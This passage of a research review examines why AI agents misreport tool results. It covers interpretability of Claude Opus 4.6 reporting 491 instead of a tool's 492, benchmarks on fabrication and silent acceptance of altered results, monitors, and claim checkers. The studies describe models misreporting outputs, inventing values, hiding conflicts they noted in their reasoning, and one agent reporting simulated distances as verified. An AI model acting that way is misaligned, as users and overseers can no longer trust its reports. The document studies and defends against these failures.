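Anthropic investigated the case with an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal signals that led a model to write a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to re-express the model's activations as "features". Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number with a certain ending. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature strengthened or weakened later features and contributed to the word the model wrote. The graph shows the features as points and these influences as arrows.

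A full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many points and explains about four-fifths as much of the behaviour.

The graph for Opus 4.6 showed two competing paths. Both ran through attention, the operation by which a model draws information from earlier parts of its input. Attention to the tool result picked up an "ends in 92" feature and favoured 492, while attention to the user's message picked up an "ends in 91" feature. The model had computed 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. The path from the user's message was stronger, so the model wrote 491.

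A graph like this is a hypothesis about the model, because the network of features only approximates the original model and leaves some of the activity in "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by turning features up or down in the original model and checking whether its output changes as predicted. Anthropic reports no such test for the 492 case. One test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then reports 492.

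The published diagram also doesn't show why the path to 491 determined the answer. In the original method, the researchers take the pattern of attention as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain where attention goes in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They found that some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally attend more to text that the model's features mark as a correct answer. When they moved the "correct answer" feature to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the model's choice changed. A similar tendency in Opus 4.6 could have favoured 491, but that is a guess.

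### Would a correct result lose in the same way?

The same competition between the two paths could also lead the model to misreport a correct tool result. The model has no direct access to the truth, only to the tool's number and the one it computed itself. If it had miscalculated 492 while reading the problem and the tool had returned 491, it could still have reported 492. Anthropic's description of the pattern also includes surprising results, and some surprising results are correct.

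Models probably override correct tool results less often than wrong ones, though. Anthropic describes the precomputed 491 as robustly represented, and a wrong calculation may well be represented more weakly than a right one. This fits the behaviour in *ClashEval*, where models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was right but resisted wrong documents fairly often.

The mechanism also depends on the kind of question. A model can solve a small math problem from the prompt alone, but it can't work out today's share price that way. For a price lookup, any number that competes with the tool's result would have to come from memory or from earlier in the conversation.

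### Was it a lie?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker means to mislead. An initial analysis of the model's activations found features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic considered whether the model was lying. After computing the graph, Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on its earlier calculation and had not intended to deceive.

The timing supports that conclusion. The deception-related features that Anthropic shows became active on the words after "491", and a model writes from left to right, so that activity cannot have caused the number. The graph itself is weaker evidence that deception played no part, because the error nodes or the parts that the researchers removed could hide a deceptive influence.

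Anthropic thinks the later activity occurred because the model recognised the discrepancy after writing 491 and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading, even deceptive. The evidence comes from features, an activation oracle and simulated user replies.

The features relate to deception, false information and deliberate errors. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, and those names can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even when they studied simple addition, where they could check every case. A "deception" feature might respond to any statement that conflicts with earlier text, as feature 491 did.

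Models seem to have signals for such conflicts. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. They found "concordance heads", which respond when a stated answer fits the question, and "discordance heads", which respond when it doesn't. They could switch the model's reply from "Yes" to "No" by changing the input to these heads. The same heads distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones. Such a signal could register that 491 conflicts with 492 even if the model had no intention to mislead.

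The second kind of evidence comes from an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used one to uncover a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. Anthropic's oracle, applied to the token after "491", produced the sentence "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response."

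Oracles are unreliable, so this apparent admission of deception is weak evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists invented details and vagueness among their faults. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and base its answer on that text. If the oracle recovered both 492 and 491, it could have concluded by itself that the assistant was being deceptive, as a human reader might.

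In a secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle gave the right word 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left 19.4% of the items. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) also found that agreement between repeated samples was the best guide to confidence when an oracle answers in free text. Anthropic quotes two readings that mention manipulation or deception and doesn't report how many others agreed. Its oracle was also built differently from the ones in these tests, and it writes free-form descriptions instead of answering questions.

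Natural language autoencoders, a related method that also describes activations in words, have similar problems. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions lacked support in the source text or contradicted it. In one case, the text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description offered several other names. Yet a judging model could often predict from the descriptions alone whether the original model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

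Those percentages do not mean that most claims were false about the model, because a statement such as "the assistant is being deceptive" would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention deception, even if it described the activation correctly. The results suggest that such descriptions are more useful as leads than as findings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, which found that activation oracles did not clearly help automated agents that investigate models.

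For the third kind of evidence, Anthropic had the model continue the conversation in the user's place. One reply was "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This test doesn't depend on feature names or an oracle. But the model had the whole transcript in its input by then, so the reply can't show what it had registered while writing the answer. Users also ask "are you sure?" after correct answers, so a fair comparison would sample replies to the same transcript with a faithful report of 492. Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison.

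The evidence suggests that the model first makes an error in choosing the number, and that some internal sign of the mismatch follows. It does not establish that the model's later state is "deceptive". Anthropic has no evidence that the behaviour spreads to other forms of deception, but mentions this as a theoretical concern.

This explanation also covers only a single case. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations of this type come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A short math problem with one tool call fits that description much better than a many-step agent run.

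### A memorised answer that beat a correct calculation

The same system card describes a failure in which the model overrode a correct value. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle correctly as 24 and then wrote 48. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote in its reasoning. Its final message derived S = 24 and, in the next sentence, gave the area as 48.

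The cause seems to be a mistake in the training data. The answer key for this problem listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, applied to a token from the problem statement, described a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

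The oracle's reading is not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic built the oracle from an early version of Opus 4.6. If that version had already trained on the problem, the 48 could have come from the oracle's own training. The faulty answer key is better evidence, because it comes from the training records and doesn't depend on interpreting activations. Here too, Anthropic reports no test in which it suppressed the feature.

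The 24 was much like a correct tool result, although no tool was involved. It was right and appeared in the model's input shortly before the answer. If training has tied a wrong answer to a familiar question, that answer could override a calculator's result, just as it overrode the model's own calculation.

How often this happens to tool results is unknown. The model had trained on this problem, whereas most users' questions are new to it. A tool result also arrives marked as coming from outside, and the model may have instructions to trust it. Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing of this kind in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it often outside training. The risk is probably greatest for well-known questions with a wrong or outdated standard answer.

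### Copying from documents and recalling from memory

Research on RAG covers many more answers, but in less detail. Much of it compares a language model's attention heads with its feed-forward layers. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another, and some, called copying heads, reproduce that information. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and appear to store much of what the model memorised in training.

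In the influential paper *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model contradicts or goes beyond an accurate document when information from the copying heads gets lost and the later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge. They studied Llama2-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the unsupported content.

Each answer received two kinds of score. The context score measures how similar the token being written is, in the model's internal representation, to the document tokens that an attention head attends to most. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's provisional prediction of the next token. In the unfaithful answers, the average context score was lower for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores.

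These are correlations, and the first partly results from how it was measured. An answer that departs from the document will usually be less similar to it, whatever caused the departure. That may be why almost every head showed the difference.

Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward layers, then measured how the probability of faithful answers changed. It changed much more than when they did the same to other heads and layers. This is causal evidence that faithful answers depend on these heads and layers, but it doesn't show that they cause the misreports that occur without interference.

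One study found that when Llama2-7B misreported its source text, its attention heads had mostly attended to the relevant passage, but the model lost the information later, while generating the answer. If that holds for other models, pointing them to the right passage won't be enough to prevent misreporting.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result using a different method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. They traced each part of an answer back to the text that had contributed to it. Unfaithful parts drew more on what the model had just written and less on the document. This is also a correlation. They used it to detect errors but did not test it by intervention.

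### Switching off the layers that store knowledge

If stored knowledge causes misreports, suppressing the layers that supply it should reduce them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaMA3-8B in *ParamMute*. They first looked for feed-forward layers in which more neurons were active during unfaithful answers, and found them in the middle-to-deep part of the network.

In that first step, the researchers collected the answers by asking the questions without a document, and called an answer unfaithful if it conflicted with the correct document. The extra activity may therefore reflect the model recalling a wrong belief rather than ignoring a document.

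To test whether these layers help cause the unfaithful answers, the researchers suppressed the layers, which made those answers less probable. They then switched off eight layers completely and tested the model on questions from six datasets where its stored answer was wrong and the document was right. They also trained some versions to rely more on documents. In the table, context recall is roughly the share of answers that contain the document's answer, and memory recall is roughly the share that contain the model's stored answer. The first row is the average across the six datasets.

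| Version of LLaMA3-8B | Context recall (%) | Memory recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Selected layers off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Training, selected layers off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, random layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 |

Switching off the selected layers cut the untrained model's memory recall by more than 4 points. Training alone achieved most of the same benefit, and switching off the layers after training cut memory recall by only another 0.8 points and left context recall unchanged. Switching off random layers after training made both figures slightly worse, so the choice of layers matters.

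As in *ClashEval*, stored beliefs explain only some of the errors. In the unmodified model, context and memory recall add up to about 74%, so roughly a quarter of the answers contained neither the document's answer nor the old one. Turning off the selected layers to suppress stored knowledge reduced the errors that came from it, but about a quarter of the answers still contained neither.

Switching off layers can also do damage. When Huang and colleagues switched off ten layers instead of eight, context recall dropped sharply. The model evidently needed the additional layers to use the document.

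### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, start with the document instead of the model's layers. They let a model answer a question, delete one sentence from the document, and calculate how the model's probabilities for the same answer change. They repeat this for every sentence. The score for sentence *c* is

score(*c*) = Σ JSD(predictions with the full document, predictions without *c*)

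The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The sentence with the highest score influenced the answer most. When a model answered that a mosquito has two wings, the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings" scored highest, and the token "two" showed the largest change.

The researchers test which text the answer depends on by changing the input while holding the answer fixed, which makes the test causal. The method identified the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods.

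Li and colleagues then used the same comparison to rank the model's heads and feed-forward layers, and found the most relevant heads mainly in the higher layers. They checked the ranking against a second measure, but the check is weak because they compared each measure with a combined ranking that already included it, which guarantees some agreement. The published rank correlations run from 6.65 to 8.06, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so the intended values are presumably 0.67 to 0.81.

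An intervention gives better evidence. In Qwen2-7B, the researchers turned down the five highest-ranked heads and layers by up to 30% whenever these pushed the prediction away from the response. They counted an answer as an error if it contradicted the truth even though the text it relied on contained the truth, which is close to misreporting a correct result. The error rate fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they turned down random parts. A factual accuracy score fell only from 76.1 to 75.9 with the selected parts, but to 69.4 with the random ones.

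The test used 200 questions, so the improvement is about ten answers, some of which could be due to chance. The model is also far smaller than Opus 4.6. So far, the interventions have been on small open models. Nobody has published a matching intervention on the large model that provided the most detailed account of a misreport.

The deletion test could help close that gap, since it needs only the model's probabilities and one extra run per sentence. Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" if no deletion changes it by more than 0.02 bits, because the model then probably answered from memory or had only irrelevant passages. If Anthropic's account of the 492 case is right, deleting the tool result would not have made 491 less likely.

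## What should an agent report when a result looks wrong?

In the 492 case, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the math problem correctly but told the user that the tool had returned that answer. A developer could try to prevent such misreports by requiring the agent to always repeat what the tool returned. Under that rule, the user would have learned what the tool returned but received a wrong answer to the problem.

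The rule works well when a price lookup is functioning, because the model has no better source. It does harm when a result is wrong and the model has good reason to doubt it, and it is no help when the tool returns an empty record.

### Reporting a result and believing it

An agent that reads a tool result must report accurately what the tool returned and decide whether to believe it. The rule covers only the reporting. Suppose an earlier lookup in the conversation gave yesterday's closing price as 212 dollars, and today's lookup returns 21.20. The feed may have misplaced a decimal point, or the company may have split each share into ten, which would cut the price to a tenth without any loss to shareholders. The table compares three possible answers.

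| Answer | If the feed misplaced a decimal point | If the company split its shares |
|---|---|---|
| Silent correction: "The shares are trading at 212 dollars." | About right, but the user doesn't learn that the feed is faulty | Ten times too high |
| Blind repetition: "The shares are trading at 21.20 dollars." | Ten times too low | Right, though the user may think the price has crashed |
| Open disagreement: "The lookup returned 21.20 dollars, but yesterday's close was 212. The feed may be wrong, or the company may have split its shares." | The user knows to check before trading | The user knows to check before trading |

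An agent that silently corrects the figure misreports the lookup in both columns, even where its number is about right. Repeating the figure without comment is faithful in both, but leaves out a conflict that was plain from the conversation. Openly questioning the figure serves the user whichever explanation is true, but it makes the answer longer, and users would soon skip the warnings if an agent questioned every surprising figure. A better agent would first search for news of a share split and then report what it found.

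An agent can follow a strict rule for reporting results, because it never needs to attribute to a tool a value that the tool didn't return. Whether it should believe a result depends on the evidence. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the same openness to revision that helps a model correct a weak belief can also lead it to abandon a strong, correct one. This harm occurred mostly when the model's own answer already had better support than the tool could be expected to provide.

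### How often agents repeat wrong results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measured blind repetition in 14 models with three tools. The researchers altered only the part of each correct tool result that mattered for the answer. The table shows how often, on average, the altered content reached the final answer. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

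| Tool | Example of a plausible alteration | Adopted (%) | Adopted although the model knew the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A former German chancellor replaces the current one | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent (a second model that summarises documents) | A summary gives the wrong mechanism for a well-known neural network design | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | A number is up to twice or half its true size, sometimes with the wrong sign | 35.5 | 33.5 |

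The models also accepted some less plausible alterations. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models adopted it in 12.6% of cases.

All of these answers are faithful, since they agree with what the tool returned. Any mistake was in believing the tool, which was sometimes reasonable. A model that remembers one chancellor should usually trust a newer search result that names another. That reasoning doesn't apply to facts that never change. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results.

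Other studies found lower rates with other tools. *ToolGate* (2026) tested agents that interpret images and found that a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted results lowered accuracy on math problems from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet. Each model had fewer than 30 graded trials on corrupted problems.

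The models seldom told users about conflicts they had written about in their own reasoning, which is more troubling than the adoption rates. Qwen3-30B-Think adopted an altered code result in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned the correct value in 73% of them, but none of the final answers warned the user. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted altered search or code results included a warning. The share was 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users in about half of the search runs in which it adopted an altered result.

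The answer format may have discouraged warnings, because the search and code prompts required the response to end with a single value. An agent could still put a warning above that value, as Muse-Glimmer-30B did.

Models also often fail to mention other conflicts. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents task instructions that conflicted with a user's stored preferences, and the agents did not mention the conflict in 89.0% of 1,383 runs. A few disclosed it with little extra work. In one case, the model produced the data format that the instructions required, then noted that the user preferred plain wording and added a one-line version.

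In longer runs, an agent may acknowledge evidence of a mistake and carry on anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found 68 in which evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in 7 of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19. In one of the 19, an agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Because these runs all failed, the counts don't show how often agents catch such problems in time.

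### Right answers that hide a bad result

An agent can also receive a wrong result, reach the right answer and never mention the problem. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, an ICML 2026 paper, measured how often this happens. The researchers started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools.

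They did this 3,175 times with three models and six kinds of replacement. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that they judged. In 54.8%, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both figures are shares of all judged runs, about 63% of the correct answers came with no acknowledgement. The models often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

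The recovery rate is high partly because the fault happened only once, so an agent could search again and find the right page without realising that the earlier one was wrong. In the search test of *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, by contrast, the researchers altered the results of every query to support the same false answer. The faulty calculator in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave the same wrong value each time an agent entered the same expression, so repeating the calculation would only have seemed to confirm the error.

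Silent recovery gets full marks for accuracy because an accuracy score measures only the final value. It does badly on honest reporting because the user never learns that a source failed and may rely on it again. An accuracy score can also reward an agent that ignored the tool and guessed correctly.

Silent recovery is sometimes fine, though. If a search returns an irrelevant page and the next one returns the right page, few users want to hear about it. An agent should report the problem when the conflict remains unresolved or the user has reason to care whether the tool works. The 54.8% is therefore an upper limit on how often the agents recovered but should have said more.

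Task-completion scores can also miss errors in what an agent reports. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through multi-step tasks and injected a single fault into some runs. When the fault was an altered value, the agents left files, bookings and other records in the expected state 60.4% of the time. This is close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs of the same task agreed. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it reports, not what it does.

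### When the tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also fail to return an answer, and the agent must then say truthfully what happened. How well it does so depends heavily on whether the tool returns an explicit error. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where the call had worked.

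*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested this with 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as a bank's account records. The model had to call a tool, and the tool never returned a usable value. In one example, the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns the status "ok" with the unreadable value `#Zx!!`. The study sorts the possible responses into four groups:

- An honest report says that the service returned an unreadable value.
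- An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances."
- A hedged answer passes on `#Zx!!` with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication states an invented balance, or gives `#Zx!!` as the balance without a warning.

An agent that always repeats the tool would give the balance as `#Zx!!`, which the study counts as fabrication.

In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the 688 questions that the tool was designed to answer. With a typical system prompt, 14.10% of its responses were dishonest, meaning fabrications or unfaithful refusals. The rate was zero when the tool signalled an error and 45.3% when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Some of those dishonest answers may only have repeated "[REDACTED]", which is much less harmful than inventing a balance.

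A short addition to the prompt eliminated most dishonest responses, reducing them to 0.87%. It required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and it listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. With an instruction to check the result but no named alternative to answering, the rate was 6.54%. The model apparently needed an approved way to report that it had no answer. None of the nine agent frameworks examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

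Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show how this addition affects normal answers.

### A monitor that checks for invented values

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied failures in a more realistic setting, with actual files, databases and a local web server. The researchers injected nine types of fault while four agents worked on 30 multi-step tasks, producing 2,100 faulted runs. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of these runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%.

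"Fabricated" is broader here than in the bank example and covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact. In one case, a file read returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. That total counts as fabricated even though it is faithful to the tool result.

Incomplete data of this kind led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate for any fault. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1% in an honest failure. Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying problem "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and bases its answer on it.

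They then added a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each further step and can send the agent a correction. Before the final answer goes out, it passes through up to four checks:

- A program extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate it.
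- For totals, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows.
- In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. In an earlier version, a language model judged directly whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. Leaving most of the checking to a program avoids this problem.

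| Outcome | Without monitor (%) | With monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all faults | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Honest failure, all faults | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| Fabricated answer, all faults | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Fabricated answer, incomplete data only | 38.3 | 32.1 |

The monitor reduced fabricated answers for all four agents but added an average of 6.4 model calls per run. It also lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers by 5.7 points. An answer with one genuine value and one invented value can still pass the check for invented values.

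The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where agents fabricated most. A shortened file doesn't produce an error, so in 224 of 324 such runs the monitor never intervened. Even someone carefully comparing the answer with the tool results would have accepted the revenue figure of 32,000.

It is better to fix this in the tool. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search that matched 4,772 documents, returned 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that repeats this is faithful to the tool's output but badly understates the number of matches. In 1,200 test runs, the researchers compared such outputs with versions that stated what was missing. These versions reduced the rate of unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values by 62 to 92 percentage points.

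### Asking agents to speak up

Telling a model in general terms to be careful doesn't seem to help much when a result looks normal. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but this didn't reliably make them notice more faults. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction never to invent data reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help when data was incomplete. A short warning did help models detect a broken calculator's mistakes in *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent tool errors. Kraishan suggests that those models had an easier job because they were asked to judge a single output, instead of having to spot a fault in the middle of a task.

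*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested more specific instructions on six models. One instruction tells the model to state the competing claims and the basis for each, to say which one it uses and why, and not to present an open question as settled. This lowered average adoption of the altered values by only 1 to 3.4 points, depending on the tool. But adoption is a poor measure of this instruction, because an answer can state both values, explain the conflict and still settle on the altered one. The study doesn't report how often the instruction led models to disclose a conflict.

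Telling models to seek independent evidence when a result seemed doubtful worked better. Average adoption of altered code results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy with correct results stayed about the same. Telling models to compare each result with prior knowledge was more effective for altered search results, reducing adoption from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also made them reject correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%.

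The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yet in Kraishan's tests, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than sibling models without extended reasoning. This conflict may come partly from Kraishan's measure, which counts a fault as missed if the agent spots it but doesn't mention it. The Qwen runs that had the correct value in the reasoning but no warning in the answer show that this can happen.

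### What a fair test has to include

A fair test needs to include correct, wrong and missing tool results, and to score each kind separately. As the table shows, an agent can score well on any one kind by following a crude rule, and an average could hide its poor scores on the others.

| Tool result | Good answer | Crude habit that also scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the value without a false alarm | Always repeat the tool |
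| Wrong, with grounds for doubt | Says what the tool returned and why it is doubtful | Always prefer the model's own answer |
| Missing or incomplete | Says that the tool returned no usable or complete answer | Always declare failure |

A test has to give the agent a reason to doubt the faulty result, for instance an earlier result that contradicts it or a calculation the agent can repeat. Otherwise agents lose points for not guessing. Some faults should persist when the agent tries again, because if a fault disappears after one call, an agent can score well by repeating searches for no reason.

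For wrong results, the test should also score what the agent found separately from what it told the user. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) notes that a final answer can be wrong because the agent accepted the first result, checked it against more bad evidence, or found the correction and still drew the wrong conclusion. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of shopping agents, therefore records separately whether the agent recovered the correct value and whether its final answer solved the task. In one of its cases, the agent fetched the correct value again and then overwrote it while reasoning.

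Testing agents on correct results also shows how often they raise false alarms. Kraishan's 58.8% rate for altered values is only 32 points above the 26.8% rate for calls that worked, so on its own it would make detection look better than it is. Of these studies, Kraishan's comes closest to a fair test because it includes working calls, explicit errors and altered values. However, it scores what the agent writes just after the tool call, not whether the final answer tells the user what the tool returned.

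## How can an answer be checked against the results?

A developer whose agent is already in use has no answer key, but does have the tool results. Software can compare each final answer with them in five steps:

1. Save the raw tool results outside the model.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. Find the part of the results that bears on each claim.
4. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the results.
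5. Correct the answer, or flag it for review.

Suppose a lookup shows that class A shares closed at a provisional 212 US dollars and class B shares at 198. The agent answers, "Class A closed at 212 dollars and class B at 189. Class A rose 3% on the day."

| Claim | Matching part of the record | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A closed at 212 dollars | Class A: 212, provisional | Supported | Keep |
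| Class B closed at 189 dollars | Class B: 198 | Contradicted | Replace 189 with 198 |
| Class A rose 3% on the day | None | Absent | Delete, or look up the previous close |

The corrected answer still leaves out the word "provisional". The procedure starts from the claims in the answer, so it can't find what the answer omits. To catch a dropped row or qualifier, a checker also has to work from the record to the answer.

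The saved results should come from the software that runs the tools, because the model's own account of its work may be wrong. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which that software writes a receipt for every tool call, with a digital signature the model can't forge. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, gives a judging model a checklist for tracing claims back to such records. The judge has to find the tool call behind a claim and confirm that the returned data supports it, even if the agent says it has already verified the claim.

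### Matching values with a program

Claims about single values are the easiest to check. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the model tie each number it writes to an entry in the data. The software that displays the answer then compares the two under rules the developer set in advance, such as whether 211.96 may appear as 212. It marks the numbers that pass and treats all others as unverified.

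Basu's system also checks counts and claims that a search found nothing. In a test on 1,800 answers, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error, it detected 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found. Each check took less than 15 milliseconds. But real misreports are more varied than the inserted errors, which were exactly the kind the program looks for, such as "3 emails" changed to "5 emails".

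The system is weaker on inferences. If an agent writes that Alice seems stressed, the system confirms only that the search returned emails from Alice. The system also relies on the model to tag each claim with its source. Between 8% and 15% of responses lacked these tags, depending on the model, and the system treats every claim in such responses as unsupported.

Counting shared words is a poor way to check claims in prose. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage. Across 20 cases, it accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims. When they added checks for contradictions and for mismatched numbers and names, it accepted none. On a separate set of 384 claims and passages, the improved rule still accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims.

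A claim can be wrong even when every number in it matches the source. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), which a model summarised as "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers appear in the report, so a checker has to interpret the sentence to find the mistake.

### Models that judge support

Grounding checkers of this kind are either small models trained for the task or general-purpose language models. A trained entailment model estimates whether a passage implies a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a model with 770 million parameters could match GPT-4's accuracy at this task for one four-hundredth of the cost. *LettuceDetect* (2025) labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported, so it can highlight the unsupported words. A general-purpose model can act as a judge without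 special training, but each judgement costs more. *ToolFailBench* uses two such models among its three raters.

RT4CHART uses a general-purpose model, GPT-4o mini. The model first splits each sentence of the answer into claims without seeing the documents, so they can't influence how it words the claims. It then compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence stretches of the documents, and finally with their full text. The final pass finds support that is spread across the text, such as when one sentence says who can extend a free trial and a distant one says for how long. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if the documents contradict even one claim or don't contain it.

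Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from two versions of RAGTruth in which people had labeled errors that the original annotators missed. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contained an error, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the checker flagged.

| Checker | Precision, 408 answers (%) | Recall, 408 answers (%) | Precision, 2,675 answers (%) | Recall, 2,675 answers (%) |
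|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 |
| Vectara, a commercial checker | 100.0 | 26.9 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| *LettuceDetect* | 92.1 | 23.3 | 90.7 | 54.5 |
| One direct prompt to GPT-4o mini | 86.1 | 63.0 | not tested | not tested |

RT4CHART reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.776 on the smaller set and 0.845 on the larger one. Vectara, the next best of the established checkers, reached 0.424 and 0.724. Most of the advantage on the smaller set seems to come from using a language model at all, since a single direct prompt scored 0.727. Splitting the answer into claims helped much more with locating the error, as the score for marking the right words was 0.404 with the full procedure and 0.081 with the direct prompt.

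LettuceDetect may have low recall because it was trained on RAGTruth's original labels. When annotators re-examined the 408 answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865, so the model may have learned to overlook similar mistakes. The larger set of errors may also favour checkers that behave like a particular language model, because Yu and colleagues reviewed only the answers on which that model disagreed with the original labels.

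RT4CHART is also poor at separating claims that the source contradicts from claims that are absent from it. It identified only 40.9% of the answers that contained a contradiction as contradictory, though it may have flagged many of the others as unsupported. Automatic correction depends on this distinction, because the system should replace a contradicted value but delete or look up an absent one. RT4CHART can also miss changes in certainty, such as a tentative finding restated as fact. Checking an answer costs about one cent.

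### Removing the evidence

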